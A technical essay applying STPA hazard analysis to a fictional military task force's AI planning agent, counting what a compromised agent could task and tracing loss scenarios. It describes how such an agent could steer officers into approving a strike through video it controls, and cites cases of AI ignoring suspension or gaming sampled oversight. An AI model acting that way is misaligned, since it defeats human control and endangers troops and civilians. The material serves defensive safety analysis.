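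A common mistake is to write the outcome instead of the context, as in "the planning agent provides a drone route order, resulting in an ambush". Nobody can turn that into a rule, because it gives no way to tell which route orders to refuse.

Another mistake is to include a cause in the entry. "The planning agent sends the drone away when it wrongly believes another drone has arrived" covers only one faulty belief, and a team that fixes it may leave the patrol exposed when the agent gives the same order for another reason. The context should state the actual situation. The source should likewise be "the planning agent", not "the compromised planning agent", because a constraint written only for a compromised agent would not apply until someone had detected the compromise.

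### A worked example: "fire enable"

Pereira and colleagues published a complete worksheet for "fire enable", one order in their fictional missile interceptor system. The hazard is an inadvertent launch. The fire control software sends the order to the launch station to allow the live firing of interceptors. Until the order arrives, the launch station discards any interceptor tasking and returns an error.

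| How the order goes wrong | What happens | Contributes to inadvertent launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The station keeps rejecting tasking, so nothing launches | No |
| Provided incorrectly | The station accepts tasking and can run a launch sequence | Yes, in combination with other wrong orders |
| Too late | The station is slower to begin a launch sequence | No |
| Too early | The station can launch for longer than it needs to | Yes |
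| Out of sequence with "fire disable" | The station may stay able to launch when nobody intends it | Yes, if the system as built allows it |
| Stopped too soon | The order is a single command with no duration | Does not apply |

A "fire enable" order does not launch a missile by itself, but it removes a barrier, so one more mistake, such as a stray tasking message, could fire one. An analyst who recorded only orders that cause harm directly would have missed it. Pereira and colleagues add that the risk of an early order depends on how early it comes and how likely the mistake is.

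The two plain "no" answers apply only to the hazard of inadvertent launch. An interceptor that can't fire at an incoming missile is also a serious problem, and the worksheet records it as one, but classes it as a mission concern. The task force lists failure to hold the road among its losses, so its analysts can't set the missing order aside in the same way.

They also cannot copy the "does not apply" entry. The danger of leaving a launcher enabled too long would normally appear in the table under a late or missing "disable" order, but the task force's launchers have no such order, so the table would omit the danger. They can fix this by giving the fires cell's spoken instruction to make the launcher safe its own row. The Missile Defense Agency's worksheets had blanks where analysts considered which necessary control actions were missing between each pair of components.

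### Listing the contexts

The phrase "provided incorrectly" in the worksheet leaves a lot open, because the analyst still has to say in which situations the order would be incorrect. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, set out a way to list them. He is the John Thomas who later wrote the handbook with Leveson. He writes a UCA as four elements,

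(S, T, CA, C),

where S is the controller, T is either "provided" or "not provided", CA is one of that controller's control actions and C is the context. The context consists of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with a value, such as "train motion: moving", and no variable may appear twice. The variables have to be ones that the system's hazards refer to. Finally, the combination counts as a UCA only if it causes at least one of those hazards.

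The procedure follows from the definition:

1. Choose a controller and one of its control actions.
2. Take the variables from the hazards and list the values each can have.
3. Write out every combination of values.
4. For each combination, decide whether giving the order would be hazardous at any time, or only if it came too early or too late.
5. Do the same for withholding the order.

If the variables have *k*₁, *k*₂, … *k*ₙ possible values, the number of contexts is *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ. Thomas uses the example of a train with automatic doors. The train may be moving or stopped, in an emergency or not, and aligned with a platform or not, so there are eight contexts for the order to open the doors. He merges these into five rows because some variables make no difference in some situations. An analyst working from memory would probably record that the doors must not open while the train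 is moving. The full list also has a row for a moving train in an emergency, where opening the doors may throw people out and keeping them shut may trap them.

For the task force's drone route order, three yes-or-no variables from H-1 and H-6 give eight contexts, which reduce to four rows:

| Would the route take the drone out of contact over enemy-held ground? | Is a patrol in a threatened area below it? | Is another drone watching that patrol? | Is it hazardous to give the order? |
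|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Yes [H-6] |
| No | Yes | No | Yes [H-1] |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Either | No |

A program can fill in every column except the last by listing every combination the variables allow. The engineers then strike out the harmless combinations, which is easier than thinking up the dangerous ones.

Because analysts choose the variables, the contexts can still be limited to what they expect. If "watched" means only that a drone is overhead, the third row will list a route order as harmless even when the remaining drone has its camera in a mode that can't pick out people. No row covers a convoy that has broken down below the drone, although its drivers are also troops in a threatened area. Thomas (2013), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, deals with the first of these problems by breaking broad variables into narrower ones. For two aircraft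 that must stay apart, he splits "future separation" into each aircraft's position, trajectory and flight plan. "Watched" would become the drone's position, its camera mode and the patrol's position. The list of contexts grows quickly, since six variables with three values each make 3⁶ = 729 contexts for one order. Thomas calls the procedure a "brute-force" approach and proposes software and shortcuts for the larger tables.

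He also uses the finished lists to check for contradictions. Let HP be true when providing an order in some context causes a hazard, and HNP be true when not providing it does. A safe rule for the controller exists only if, for every pair of hazards H₁ and H₂,

HP(H₁, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, S, CA, C).

An order must not be hazardous both to give and to withhold in the same context. Suppose two patrols are in threatened areas and the only available drone is covering the western one. Sending it east leaves the western patrol without cover, and keeping it in place leaves the eastern patrol without cover, so no instruction to the agent can solve the problem. The operations cell needs another drone or has to bring a patrol in. A similar check compares hazards with the system's purpose. If the only road to an outpost lies within reach of known enemy weapons, the truck route order is both necessary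 for supply and forbidden by H-3. Software can flag such conflicts, but people have to resolve them.

Thomas says this approach has uncovered safety requirements for spacecraft, air transport and missile defence that ordinary development had missed. For missile defence, he cites the 2006 paper by Pereira and colleagues, which is older than his context tables, so it supports STPA in general more than it supports the tables.

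### The planning agent's 20 cells

The planning agent has five kinds of control action, and checking each for the four ways a control action can be unsafe gives a table of 20 cells. The engagement proposal is feedback, but it has a row in the table because consent releases the agent's draft unchanged.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
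| Drone route | Patrol enters a threatened area with no drone overhead [H-1] | Sent to a patrol's only drone [H-1], or leads out of contact over enemy-held ground [H-6] | Sent after the patrol has already gone in [H-1] | Does not apply |
| Sensor mode | Patrol's only drone stays in a mode that can't pick out people [H-1] | Puts that drone into such a mode [H-1] | Changes the view before the fires cell has checked a target for civilians [H-2] | Does not apply |
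| Radar sector | No radar faces the direction from which aircraft are coming [H-4] | Turns away the only sensor on an approach [H-4] | Turns a radar before another sensor has taken over [H-4] | Does not apply |
| Truck route | Convoy gets no new route when enemy weapons move within reach [H-3] | Sends loaded trucks within reach of known weapons [H-3] | Sends trucks before the fires cell has dealt with those weapons [H-3] | Does not apply |
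| Engagement proposal | Attacker approaches and the fires cell gets no proposal [no hazard yet] | Names a place that holds friendly troops or civilians [H-2] | Comes before a patrol has left the target area [H-2] | Stays open after civilians arrive [H-2] |

Four cells are empty because route, mode and sector orders are single messages that hold until the next one. A drone that stays too long in the wrong place falls under the missing or late route order that should have moved it. The proposal differs because it stays on the fires cell's screen, ready for approval, until someone deals with it, and the agent has no order for withdrawing it.

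The missing proposal has no hazard to link to, since none of the six hazards covers an attack that the task force sees and fails to answer. Leveson and Thomas treat an entry like this as a sign that the hazard list may be incomplete. The task force therefore adds H-7: the task force has detected an attacker and is not ready to engage it. [L-1, L-3]

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that this step of STPA needed little modification for AI systems. However, judging whether an action was given, came late or lasted too long often depended on the people and organisation around the system as well as technical timing. The engagement proposal raises the same difficulty. If the agent sends a proposal at 14:00 and an officer first sees it at 14:20, the analysts have to decide which time counts and record their decision. When judging whether a proposal is late, they should use the time the officer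 saw it, because the attacker has been approaching in the meantime.

Six of the entries, written out in full, are:

- UCA-1: The planning agent provides a drone route order to the only drone watching a patrol in a threatened area. [H-1]
- UCA-2: The planning agent does not provide a sensor mode order when the only drone above a patrol in a threatened area is in a mode that can't pick out people. [H-1]
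- UCA-3: The planning agent provides a radar sector order before another sensor has begun to watch the approach that the radar is leaving. [H-4]
- UCA-4: The planning agent provides a truck route order that takes loaded trucks within reach of known enemy weapons. [H-3]
- UCA-5: The planning agent provides an engagement proposal for a place that holds friendly troops or civilians. [H-2]
- UCA-6: The planning agent leaves an engagement proposal open for approval after civilians have entered the target area. [H-2]

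In UCA-4, "known" means known to the task force. The entry applies even if the operations cell has a report of the weapons that the agent never received. UCA-5 stays on the list because the approval gate may fail.

### Orders that are harmless until combined

Examining orders one at a time can miss a loss that only happens when two orders combine. Suppose enemy helicopters could fly up a side valley that leads to the road. One radar and one drone watch the valley, and no patrol is below the drone.

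| | Drone stays | Drone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Radar keeps its sector | Both watch the valley | The radar watches the valley |
| Radar turns away | The drone watches the valley | Nothing watches the valley [H-4] |

Either order is acceptable alone. If the agent sends one and then the other, a good context table is enough, because by the second order the remaining sensor is the only one left. But if the agent sends both in the same second, a check on each order will find the other sensor still in place and let both through. The same thing can happen when the agent turns the radar while an officer moves the drone. The analysts need an entry for the pair: the planning agent provides a radar sector order and a drone route order that together remove the last sensors watching an approach. [H-4]

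Five kinds of action make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, few enough to check by hand. A drone route and a truck route are dangerous together if the drone leaves a stretch of threatened road as the trucks enter it. A sensor mode order and an engagement proposal are worse, because the agent could switch the camera to a view that hides people just as it proposes to fire on them, and the fires cell relies on that video to judge the proposal. Pairing orders of the same kind, such as route orders to two drones watching the same patrol, adds five more pairs, for a total of 15.

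Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical with groups of three or more actions and a second controller. If the agent can give or withhold each of its five kinds of action, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The operations cell can give six kinds of order to the same drones, radars and trucks, which raises the total to 2¹¹ = 2,048, even without considering timing.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents STPA-Teaming, an extension of STPA for controllers that share a task. The analyst first adds to the control structure how the controllers work together. Kopeikin defines nine ways they can do so, based on how human teams take on roles, shift authority and coordinate. The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions across controllers, and finally for causes in how the controllers cooperate. An algorithm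 starts with abstract groups of actions to keep the number of combinations manageable, and software can do part of the work.

Analysts search for unsafe combinations by looking for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the task force, a gap would exist if the operations cell left the side valley to the agent but the agent's instructions covered only the main road. If their authority overlapped, both could send drones to the same patrol and leave another with none. When the operations cell suspends the agent, authority transfers, and the drones keep flying their last routes until an officer takes them over. A mismatch exists if the operations cell must answer for a drone that the agent can move without telling anyone.

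Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and because Kopeikin also developed the method, some of the gain may have come from a fresh look by an expert. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that would exchange data by laser and must keep their beams pointed at each other in flight. It found that poor coordination, as well as component failure, could break the link. The system was still an early concept, so nobody could compare these findings with actual flights.

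Engineers have other ways to manage shared control. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* describes an earlier method that takes the UCAs already found for each controller and looks for conflicts between them, with a case from the car industry. Thomas's thesis analyses a nuclear plant in which four controllers can close the same steam valve, and a priority module decides whose command reaches it. A priority rule works when orders for one component conflict, but it would not help with the side valley, where the orders go to different units and both can obey.

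### When to stop

Pereira and colleagues consider the search complete when analysts have examined every control action. They contrast this with fault tree analysis, an older method that begins with an unwanted event and works down through the failures that could combine to cause it. Analysts can nearly always break a failure down further, so they must judge when to stop. Thomas observes that they often stop where the causes become complex, which may be where the important causes are.

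The rule covers the task force's people and ordinary software as well as the agent. The task force's controllers have 25 kinds of control action, counting the commander's orders to each cell separately and including the spoken instruction to make a launcher safe. That makes 100 table entries, a fifth of them for the agent. The operations cell's power to suspend the agent needs examining like any other control action. Suspension is unsafe if it comes too late to stop an order that would leave a patrol without cover, or if it comes while the agent is halfway through swapping two drones over that patrol.

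An analysis that follows the rule fills every cell, and a reviewer can check that none is blank. Leveson and Thomas go further and call the four categories "provably complete". They argue that a controller either gives an order or doesn't, and that an otherwise safe order can still come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. But the list has changed. Pereira and colleagues' 2006 version included orders that stop too soon but not orders that last too long. According to Thomas's thesis, orders that last too long were added to STPA in 2011, after his procedure found cases that earlier analyses had missed.

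Analysts can cover every category and still miss UCAs. An order missing from the diagram has no cells, and neither does a combination of orders unless the analysts add it. A cell may also hold several entries, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which found more than one UCA for each control action it examined. The rule requires analysts to visit every cell but includes no test for whether they have found every UCA there. For the agent's drone route order, the table of contexts provides such a test for the chosen variables. The commander's orders to the cells can contain almost anything, so for those the analysts have to rely on their own knowledge and on the people in the room.

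It helps to record a reason beside every cell marked "none" or "does not apply". For example, a drone operator can dispute the reason "a route order holds until the next one", which will stop being true if a supplier adds routes that expire after an hour.

Pereira and colleagues treat every entry as a hypothesis that analysts must confirm or reject by examining the system as designed and built. UCA-3 might be impossible, for example, because the sensor manager already does not turn a radar until another sensor has taken over. Analysts would have to read the sensor manager's rules and test them to find out.

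## Working out what a compromised agent could task

STPA-Sec lists unsafe control actions but does not measure how much of a force one controller could command. A commander deciding whether to let an AI agent onto the network will probably want that number, and the control structure diagram contains most of the information analysts need to calculate it. The count below is an illustration based on that diagram, not a step in STPA-Sec, and another analyst could reasonably define it differently.

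Security researchers use the related term "blast radius" for how far the damage from one malicious action could spread. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents built on language models, notes that some researchers define it as everything a subject can access in a permission graph, a map of which accounts may use what. Such a map does not include officers who act on an agent's advice, though much of an agent's power in a headquarters may come from its influence on them.

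### Four layers of reach

An agent can get a component to act in four ways:

| Layer | What belongs in it | In the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | Orders that take effect without anyone's approval | 48 order-unit pairs |
| Gated orders | Orders that the agent drafts and a person must approve | 6 pairs (engage, one for each launcher) |
| Influence | Orders that other controllers give because of information the agent supplies | The other 22 pairs |
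| Run-time authority | Orders that the agent gains after the analysis, through delegation or new tools | None while the tool server's menu stays the same |

Whether an order counts as gated or as influence depends on who writes it. An engagement that the fires cell approves is a gated order, because the launcher receives the agent's own draft. If an officer enables a launcher because the agent has just proposed a target, the agent's part is influence, because the officer writes the order.

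*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) ranks the authority that people delegate to agents on a similar scale, from recommendation through reversible action under approval to direct action. It helps to note beside each pair how reversible the action is, since an officer can turn a camera back within seconds but the task force has no order to recall a missile.

The same work argues that a reported result applies to a whole configuration of the model, the software around it, its environment and whoever delegates authority to it. Reach is also a property of the whole configuration. Replacing the planning agent's model with a better-behaved one leaves all 48 direct pairs in place, but deleting the truck route action from the tool server's menu removes 20 of them.

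### Units and orders

To count the direct orders, the analyst multiplies the number of units of each type by the number of orders the agent may send them without approval:

12 drones × 2 + 4 radars × 1 + 20 trucks × 1 = 48 pairs.

Those drones, radars and trucks are 36 of the 42 units, so the agent reaches 86% of units but only 63% of order-unit pairs (48 of 76).

The two shares differ because a unit counts as one reached unit if the agent can give it even one order. A drone counts although the agent can give it only two of its three orders, and a radar counts although the agent can turn it but not switch it on or off. The launchers are the only units the agent cannot order directly.

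An officer who has just learned that the agent is compromised needs the unit share, because 36 units may be acting on false orders and someone has to check each one. An administrator deciding which permissions to remove needs the pair share. Removing the sensor mode order would cut the pairs from 48 to 36 and the pair share to 47%, but the unit share would stay at 86% because the agent could still route every drone.

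Adding the six engagements that the fires cell could approve brings the total to 54 pairs (71%) and all 42 units. These six are the only pairs that fire missiles, which neither figure reflects. At any moment, the agent can use only those of the six whose launchers the fires cell has enabled. Headquarters has no order for disabling a launcher again, so the agent may be able to use more of these pairs in the evening than in the morning.

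The percentages depend on how the analysts divide up the orders. If they had treated "wide view" and "heat view" as separate orders, the agent would hold 60 of 88 pairs (68%) on the same network. The share of pairs is therefore useful for comparing one network before and after a change, if the list of orders stays the same, but nearly useless for comparing two networks.

### Which orders could kill someone

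Analysts can use the UCA list to find out which of the 48 direct pairs matter most. The list includes all four kinds of direct order, so analysts can't rule out any kind entirely. They have to sort the pairs by context instead, and the contexts change as units move.

On one afternoon, for example, three patrols are in threatened areas, each with a single drone overhead. The other nine drones have no troops or possible targets beneath them. Two of the four radars are each the only sensor covering an approach, and the other two cover the same stretch of sky. Eight trucks are loaded and have drivers in their cabs, and 12 are parked with nobody inside. No engagement is under way.

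| Order | Pairs | Could lead to deaths | Could lead only to loss of equipment | No listed loss from this order alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone route | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Sensor mode | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Radar sector | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Truck route | 20 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **48** | **16** | **9** | **23** |

A third of the agent's direct pairs could get people killed that afternoon. The nine pairs in the next column involve drones that the agent could send out of contact over enemy-held ground [H-6]. Most of the remaining 23 are orders to parked trucks and to cameras pointed at empty road. Tasking either of the two overlapping radars alone is harmless, but tasking both at once could be hazardous.

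The table covers orders that the agent could send, but a compromised agent can also do harm by not sending one. In UCA-2, for example, it leaves a patrol's only drone in a mode that can't pick out people. Counting pairs doesn't capture this, so for each unit the analyst also has to ask whether anyone other than the agent would notice a missing order. That depends on how much the operations cell is used to leaving to the agent.

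### How fast the agent could use its reach

Suppose the sensor manager executes no more than eight of the agent's orders an hour. The agent's 28 drone and radar pairs then take 28 ÷ 8 = 3.5 hours, if it uses each pair once. Truck orders go straight to the cabs, so all 20 can go out at the start. After *t* hours, the number of pairs a compromised agent could have used is

20 + min(28, 8*t*),

which is 24 after half an hour and 48 after three and a half.

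Half an hour is a sensible interval to test, and the task force could lose control of every truck in that time. AI companies have published some details of how they monitor their own coding agents, and Carlucci and colleagues questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast agents act.

A compromised agent would task the most dangerous pairs first. On the afternoon described above, eight of the 28 drone and radar pairs could lead to deaths, so the agent could task all eight within the first hour, and one would be enough for an ambush. The limit delays harm much less when an agent chooses its targets than when it makes random mistakes.

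If the sensor manager only counts orders against the limit, the agent can send all eight in the first second, whereas spacing them holds the agent to one every seven and a half minutes. Spacing also separates orders that are dangerous only together, such as turning the radar and moving the drone that watch the same side valley. When the second order arrives, the sensor manager can check whether the other sensor has already stopped watching the valley, but only if someone has written a rule that requires the check.

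The time is useful only if the operations cell can stop the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that obeys its controllers only when their commands do not interfere with its own goals. If the planning agent has to act on a suspension message, a compromised agent may ignore it, so the tool server should carry out the suspension instead.

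### Putting more orders behind a gate

One safeguard is to require an officer to approve every drone route and radar sector order, which would remove 12 + 4 = 16 pairs from the direct layer. The agent would keep 32 pairs (42%) that need no approval, 12 for sensor mode orders and 20 for truck routes. Each of these pairs involves a different unit, so the agent could still task 32 units (76%) without approval.

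The safeguard's benefit is smaller for orders that could kill. On the sample afternoon, it cuts those from 16 to 11, leaving eight truck routes and three sensor mode orders. The sensor mode orders are a serious gap, because switching a drone's camera to the wrong mode leaves the patrol as unwatched as sending the drone away [H-1].

By count alone, the task force would do better to start with a gate on truck routes, which would leave 28 direct pairs, eight of them potentially deadly. There is a fair argument for starting with drones and radars instead, because a driver reads each truck order and may decline it, while a drone goes without that check. But the driver sees only a route on a screen and may know nothing about the weapons along it.

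Approvals also take up officers' attention. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many confirmation requests cause habituation and fatigue, and propose asking people only when a decision could cause a loss. On the sample afternoon, this rule would exempt orders to turn the cameras of the nine drones with nobody beneath them.

### From the agent to the launchers

The planning agent can't fire a launcher, and the control structure shows no command from it to one. It can still bring about a strike through the information that reaches the fires cell:

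1. A false report, planted by the enemy, tells the agent that fighters are gathering in a hamlet near the road.
2. The agent sends a drone there and sets its camera to heat view. Neither order needs approval.
3. The video shows warm figures moving between buildings. Nobody can tell from it whether they are armed or how old they are.
4. The agent proposes an engagement and supplies the coordinates.
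5. The fires cell enables a launcher, confirms from the trackers that no friendly troops are nearby, looks at the video and approves.
6. The launcher fires at the agent's coordinates.

Everyone acted within their authority, and the officers did check. The trouble is where their information came from, which the analyst can see by tracing each input to its source:

| Order | What the agent supplies or shapes | What comes from elsewhere |
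|---|---|---|
| Engage (fires cell) | The proposal; the video, through drone route and sensor mode orders | Friendly positions; the commander's no-fire areas |
| Enable (fires cell) | The proposal | Launcher status |
| Drone recall (operations cell) | The agent's log | Unit positions, sensor modes, patrol reports |
| Radar emission (operations cell) | The agent's log, including its account of intelligence reports | Patrol reports, unit positions |

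The engage row contains a gap that the earlier diagram check missed. The fires cell receives friendly positions directly from the patrols' trackers, so a compromised agent would struggle to hide a patrol. Villagers carry no trackers, so unless the commander has marked the hamlet as a no-fire area, the only evidence about civilians is video from a camera that the agent aims.

Barrett and colleagues describe a similar deception in a hypothetical case. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats, and its staff check samples of the agent's work. The agent knows how they sample, so it behaves well on the messages they are likely to see and neglects others. The staff conclude that it is reliable and correct nothing. The operations cell has the same sort of evidence about the planning agent, because its officers judge the agent by a log that the agent itself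 writes.

The operations cell reads the agent's log and the fires cell reads its proposals, so in principle the agent could influence any order that either cell gives. That makes 76 pairs out of 76, but the percentage is not useful because almost any agent that reports to a headquarters would get the same score. The right-hand column of the table is more informative, because an order with nothing useful in that column depends on what the agent reports.

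### Authority gained while running

The direct and gated counts hold only while the agent's tools, units and colleagues stay the same. Richard and colleagues describe a force-allocation system that takes in new units as they come under command and starts making recommendations for them. They warn that such a system exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander has granted it. Adding ten drones to the task force would raise the planning agent's direct pairs from 48 to 68 but its share only from 63% to 64%, so a reviewer who watched only the percentage would miss the growth.

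Delegation can increase an agent's reach without changing its own permissions. Suppose the operations cell lets the planning agent start a second agent to help with drone patrols. The helper logs in with an operations officer's account, so it can send recall and emission orders. Because the planning agent tells the helper what to do, the planning agent's reach grows by 12 + 4 pairs to 64 (84%).

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), an access-control analysis from outside STAMP, includes this effect in an agent's operational reach. It also notes that an agent may be able to approve someone else's access to something it cannot access itself. Where two agents can communicate, it assumes that influence may run both ways, because the results a helper sends back can contain planted instructions. A compromised helper in the task force could therefore steer the planning agent too, so the analysts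 should assign the combined 64 pairs to both.

One way to stop such growth is to ensure that no agent can pass on more than it holds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a result of this kind for chains of agents. It defines the largest blast radius of the agent *pᵢ*, at position *i* in the chain, as

BR(*pᵢ*) = R(S(*pᵢ*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*pᵢ*) − β_consumed(*pᵢ*)}.

R(S(*pᵢ*)) is the set of resources within the agent's permitted scope. Each resource *r* has a weight, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. The two β terms are the agent's budget and the part of it already used. The agent can use a resource only if it is in scope and its weight is within the remaining budget. If neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow from one agent to the next, the set of resources each agent can use lies inside that of the agent above it.

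The helper with an officer's account breaks the condition because its scope is wider than the planning agent's. The budget is still useful because it limits the total an agent can do in a shift, whereas the sensor manager's hourly limit affects only its speed. The budget's weakness for a command network is that its weights are fixed at deployment. A drone over a patrol would weigh the same as one on the ground, although a drone's position determines whether moving it is dangerous.

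*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting high-stakes permissions only for the duration of a task and limiting which permissions a delegating agent may pass on. What an agent can task then changes through the day, so any count of it needs a time and a separate entry for the permissions the agent may grant to others. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that because agents combine with other components as they run, nobody can specify the system's boundary at design time. STPA begins by drawing that boundary, but analysts can still use the method if they decide which changes the boundary allows and redo the count after any other change.

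The more an agent can alter, the sooner a count of its orders goes out of date. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines five levels of agency, from a fixed control rule up to an agent that designs new control arrangements and objectives while running. The planning agent is much nearer the bottom because it works from a fixed menu, so counting its orders makes sense.

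### Where STAMP studies place the agent

Several teams have applied STAMP or STPA to AI agents in the past two years, often to study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The teams place the agent in different parts of the diagram, which affects what they can learn about its reach.

Barrett and colleagues put the AI inside the controlled process, beneath a human controller. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) does much the same, with data scientists as the controllers and language models that call other software as the controlled process. This arrangement suits questions about supervision, such as whether people notice a problem and act in time, but gives little help with what the agent could order. The planning agent is an automated AI controller, which Barrett and colleagues explicitly leave out, along with interactions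 among several agents. Their list of causes therefore applies to the link between the operations cell and the agent, but not to the links from the agent to the drones and trucks.

In Carlucci and colleagues' model of an AI company, a software engineer and a safety team control a coding agent, which in turn controls the company's code. The agent has two control actions, writing code and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. One of their unsafe control actions is running commands that go beyond the assigned task, and one of their hazards is an agent with more permissions than its task requires. This is close to tasking reach, but they do not count what the permissions allow. They counted loss scenarios instead, finding about 250, which they grouped into about 30 types.

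That agent's pairs would be hard to count, because a single shell command can do almost anything the agent's account permits. The planning agent's arrow for truck routes stands for 20 pairs, but nobody can say how many an arrow for "run shell commands" stands for. Pair counting works only where something such as a tool server restricts the agent to a finite list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, where a language model is one controller among several, the unsafe actions include a call to the model that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Counting the model's permissions would not uncover either.

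Doshi and colleagues come closest to calculating reach, although they don't produce a number. To check their model of the calendar assistant, they had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that leaked private information. The equivalent for the task force would be to search for any sequence of permitted orders that leaves a patrol unwatched. That would catch dangerous combinations, which a count of single pairs misses. But it would find only the bad outcomes that someone has defined, and only in sequences within the chosen length.

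Carlucci and colleagues refused to estimate how likely or how severe their hazards were, because figures based on public documents would look more solid than they are. A reach percentage can be misread in the same way. It is calculated from permissions and involves no estimate of likelihood, but a commander who hears "42%" may take it for a level of risk. Anyone who reports the figure should name the orders it is based on.

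### What the count takes for granted

The count assumes that the diagram matches what the software enforces. A leftover permission or a flaw in the tool server could add pairs that the diagram doesn't show. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, points out that a system can easily do more than its designers assumed. Its example is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX airliner had already worked well on a military tanker. Key differences in the airliner, which nobody explained to the pilots, contributed to fatal crashes. Likewise, a reach count from one headquarters is poor evidence about another that has installed the same agent.

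For the task force, analysts can test the assumption by logging in as the agent on an exercise network and trying all 76 pairs. The agent should succeed with 48, and the six engagements should wait for approval. Any other success means that the diagram, the permissions or both are wrong. The test has to include the 22 pairs the agent isn't supposed to have, which testers will miss if they check only whether the agent can do its job.

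The count also assumes that officers actually review orders before approving them. The safeguard on drone routes and radar sectors cuts the direct pairs from 48 to 32, but only by moving 16 pairs to the gated layer, so the two layers together still hold 54 pairs. If officers approve everything, the safeguard only makes each order take longer.

Even careful officers may eventually approve a bad order. If they reject nine bad orders in ten and a compromised agent tries eight times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, assuming each decision is independent. Real decisions are not independent. An officer who has rejected two strange routes may become suspicious and suspend the agent, which lowers the chance, or may tire of the interruptions, which raises it.

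The agent also writes the justification for its own proposals. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a person reviewing an agent's code usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside it, and then tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code itself. They say this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, though they inferred this from how review works and did not measure it. The task force could have its officers look at the video and the map of friendly positions before they read the agent's reasons.

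The approval log gives some evidence of how carefully officers check requests. If they took a few seconds over each one and refused none in a month, the agent may have been right every time, or nobody may have been checking. The operations cell can find out by slipping a few plainly bad requests into an exercise. If officers approve those too, the analysts should count the gated pairs as direct, which gives the planning agent 54 direct pairs.

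## From unsafe control actions to attack scenarios and safeguards

To decide which safeguards to build, the task force needs to know how each unsafe order could come about, not only that the planning agent can send 48 orders without approval. Analysts work this out in the last of STPA's four steps by writing loss scenarios.

### Working back from an order

The analyst takes one UCA and goes round the control loop, looking at each part for something that could have produced it. UCA-1, for example, is a route order to the only drone watching a patrol. The patrol could lose that drone in at least four ways:

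| Where the fault lies | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | The agent's reports are correct, but its instructions rank a valley to the east above the patrol, so it sends the drone there |
| Process model | The reports are correct, but the agent counts a replacement drone as overhead when it is still ten minutes away |
| Feedback | The replacement drone reports a false position, so the agent's records show it overhead |
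| Order on the way | The agent sends a different drone east, and the sensor manager passes the order to the patrol's drone |

In the last row the agent has done nothing wrong and UCA-1 has not occurred, but the patrol is just as exposed.

A scenario that ends with "the feedback was wrong" is unfinished, because nobody can prevent false feedback without knowing what caused it. The replacement drone might have a faulty satellite receiver, or the enemy might be interfering with the signal, and each cause needs a different remedy. A scenario must also explain why a controller holds a false belief. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose automatic brake stays off during landing because its controller wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped. The wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working. The fault lies in how the controller interprets that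 momentary zero, so a better sensor wouldn't help.

Building scenarios has depended more on the analyst's imagination than finding UCAs has. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the step "feels ad-hoc" and proposes a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario. In Class 1, the controller gives an unsafe order despite correct feedback. In Class 2, the feedback is wrong. In Class 3, a safe order does not arrive as sent. In Class 4, an order arrives intact but does not produce safe behaviour.

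The analyst writes a Class 1 scenario by copying the UCA and adding that the input correctly showed the context, then asks why the controller would make that decision. On one project, the system's experts answered in under 15 minutes. One of their answers was that the controller defaulted to one action by design and ignored other information. Thomas reports that the procedure often finds flaws nobody knew about, but that it has more steps and its rules take longer to teach. He developed the method he is assessing, but his example is persuasive. In the Class 1 scenario for the Mars Polar Lander, the computer shuts off the engines while the touchdown signal correctly shows the lander in the air. The obvious remedy is to forbid a shutdown without an active landing signal, a requirement the real software lacked.

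### Two causes of "fire enable"

The missile interceptor worksheet recorded that a wrong "fire enable" order could contribute to an inadvertent launch. Pereira and colleagues then searched the fictional system's specifications and found two ways the wrong order could come about.

One scenario involved a setting for tracks, the system's records of the objects its radar is following. The fire control computer is supposed to send "fire enable" when an operator enters a "weapons free" command and the system has at least one active track. The specification did not make clear what counted as active, so the analysts interviewed the developers and learned that operators choose the criteria. The software can retire a track after a period without radar input, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed intercept. If an operator deselects all three options, no track ever becomes inactive.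 A "weapons free" command entered by mistake long after the last threat had gone would then enable the launch station at once.

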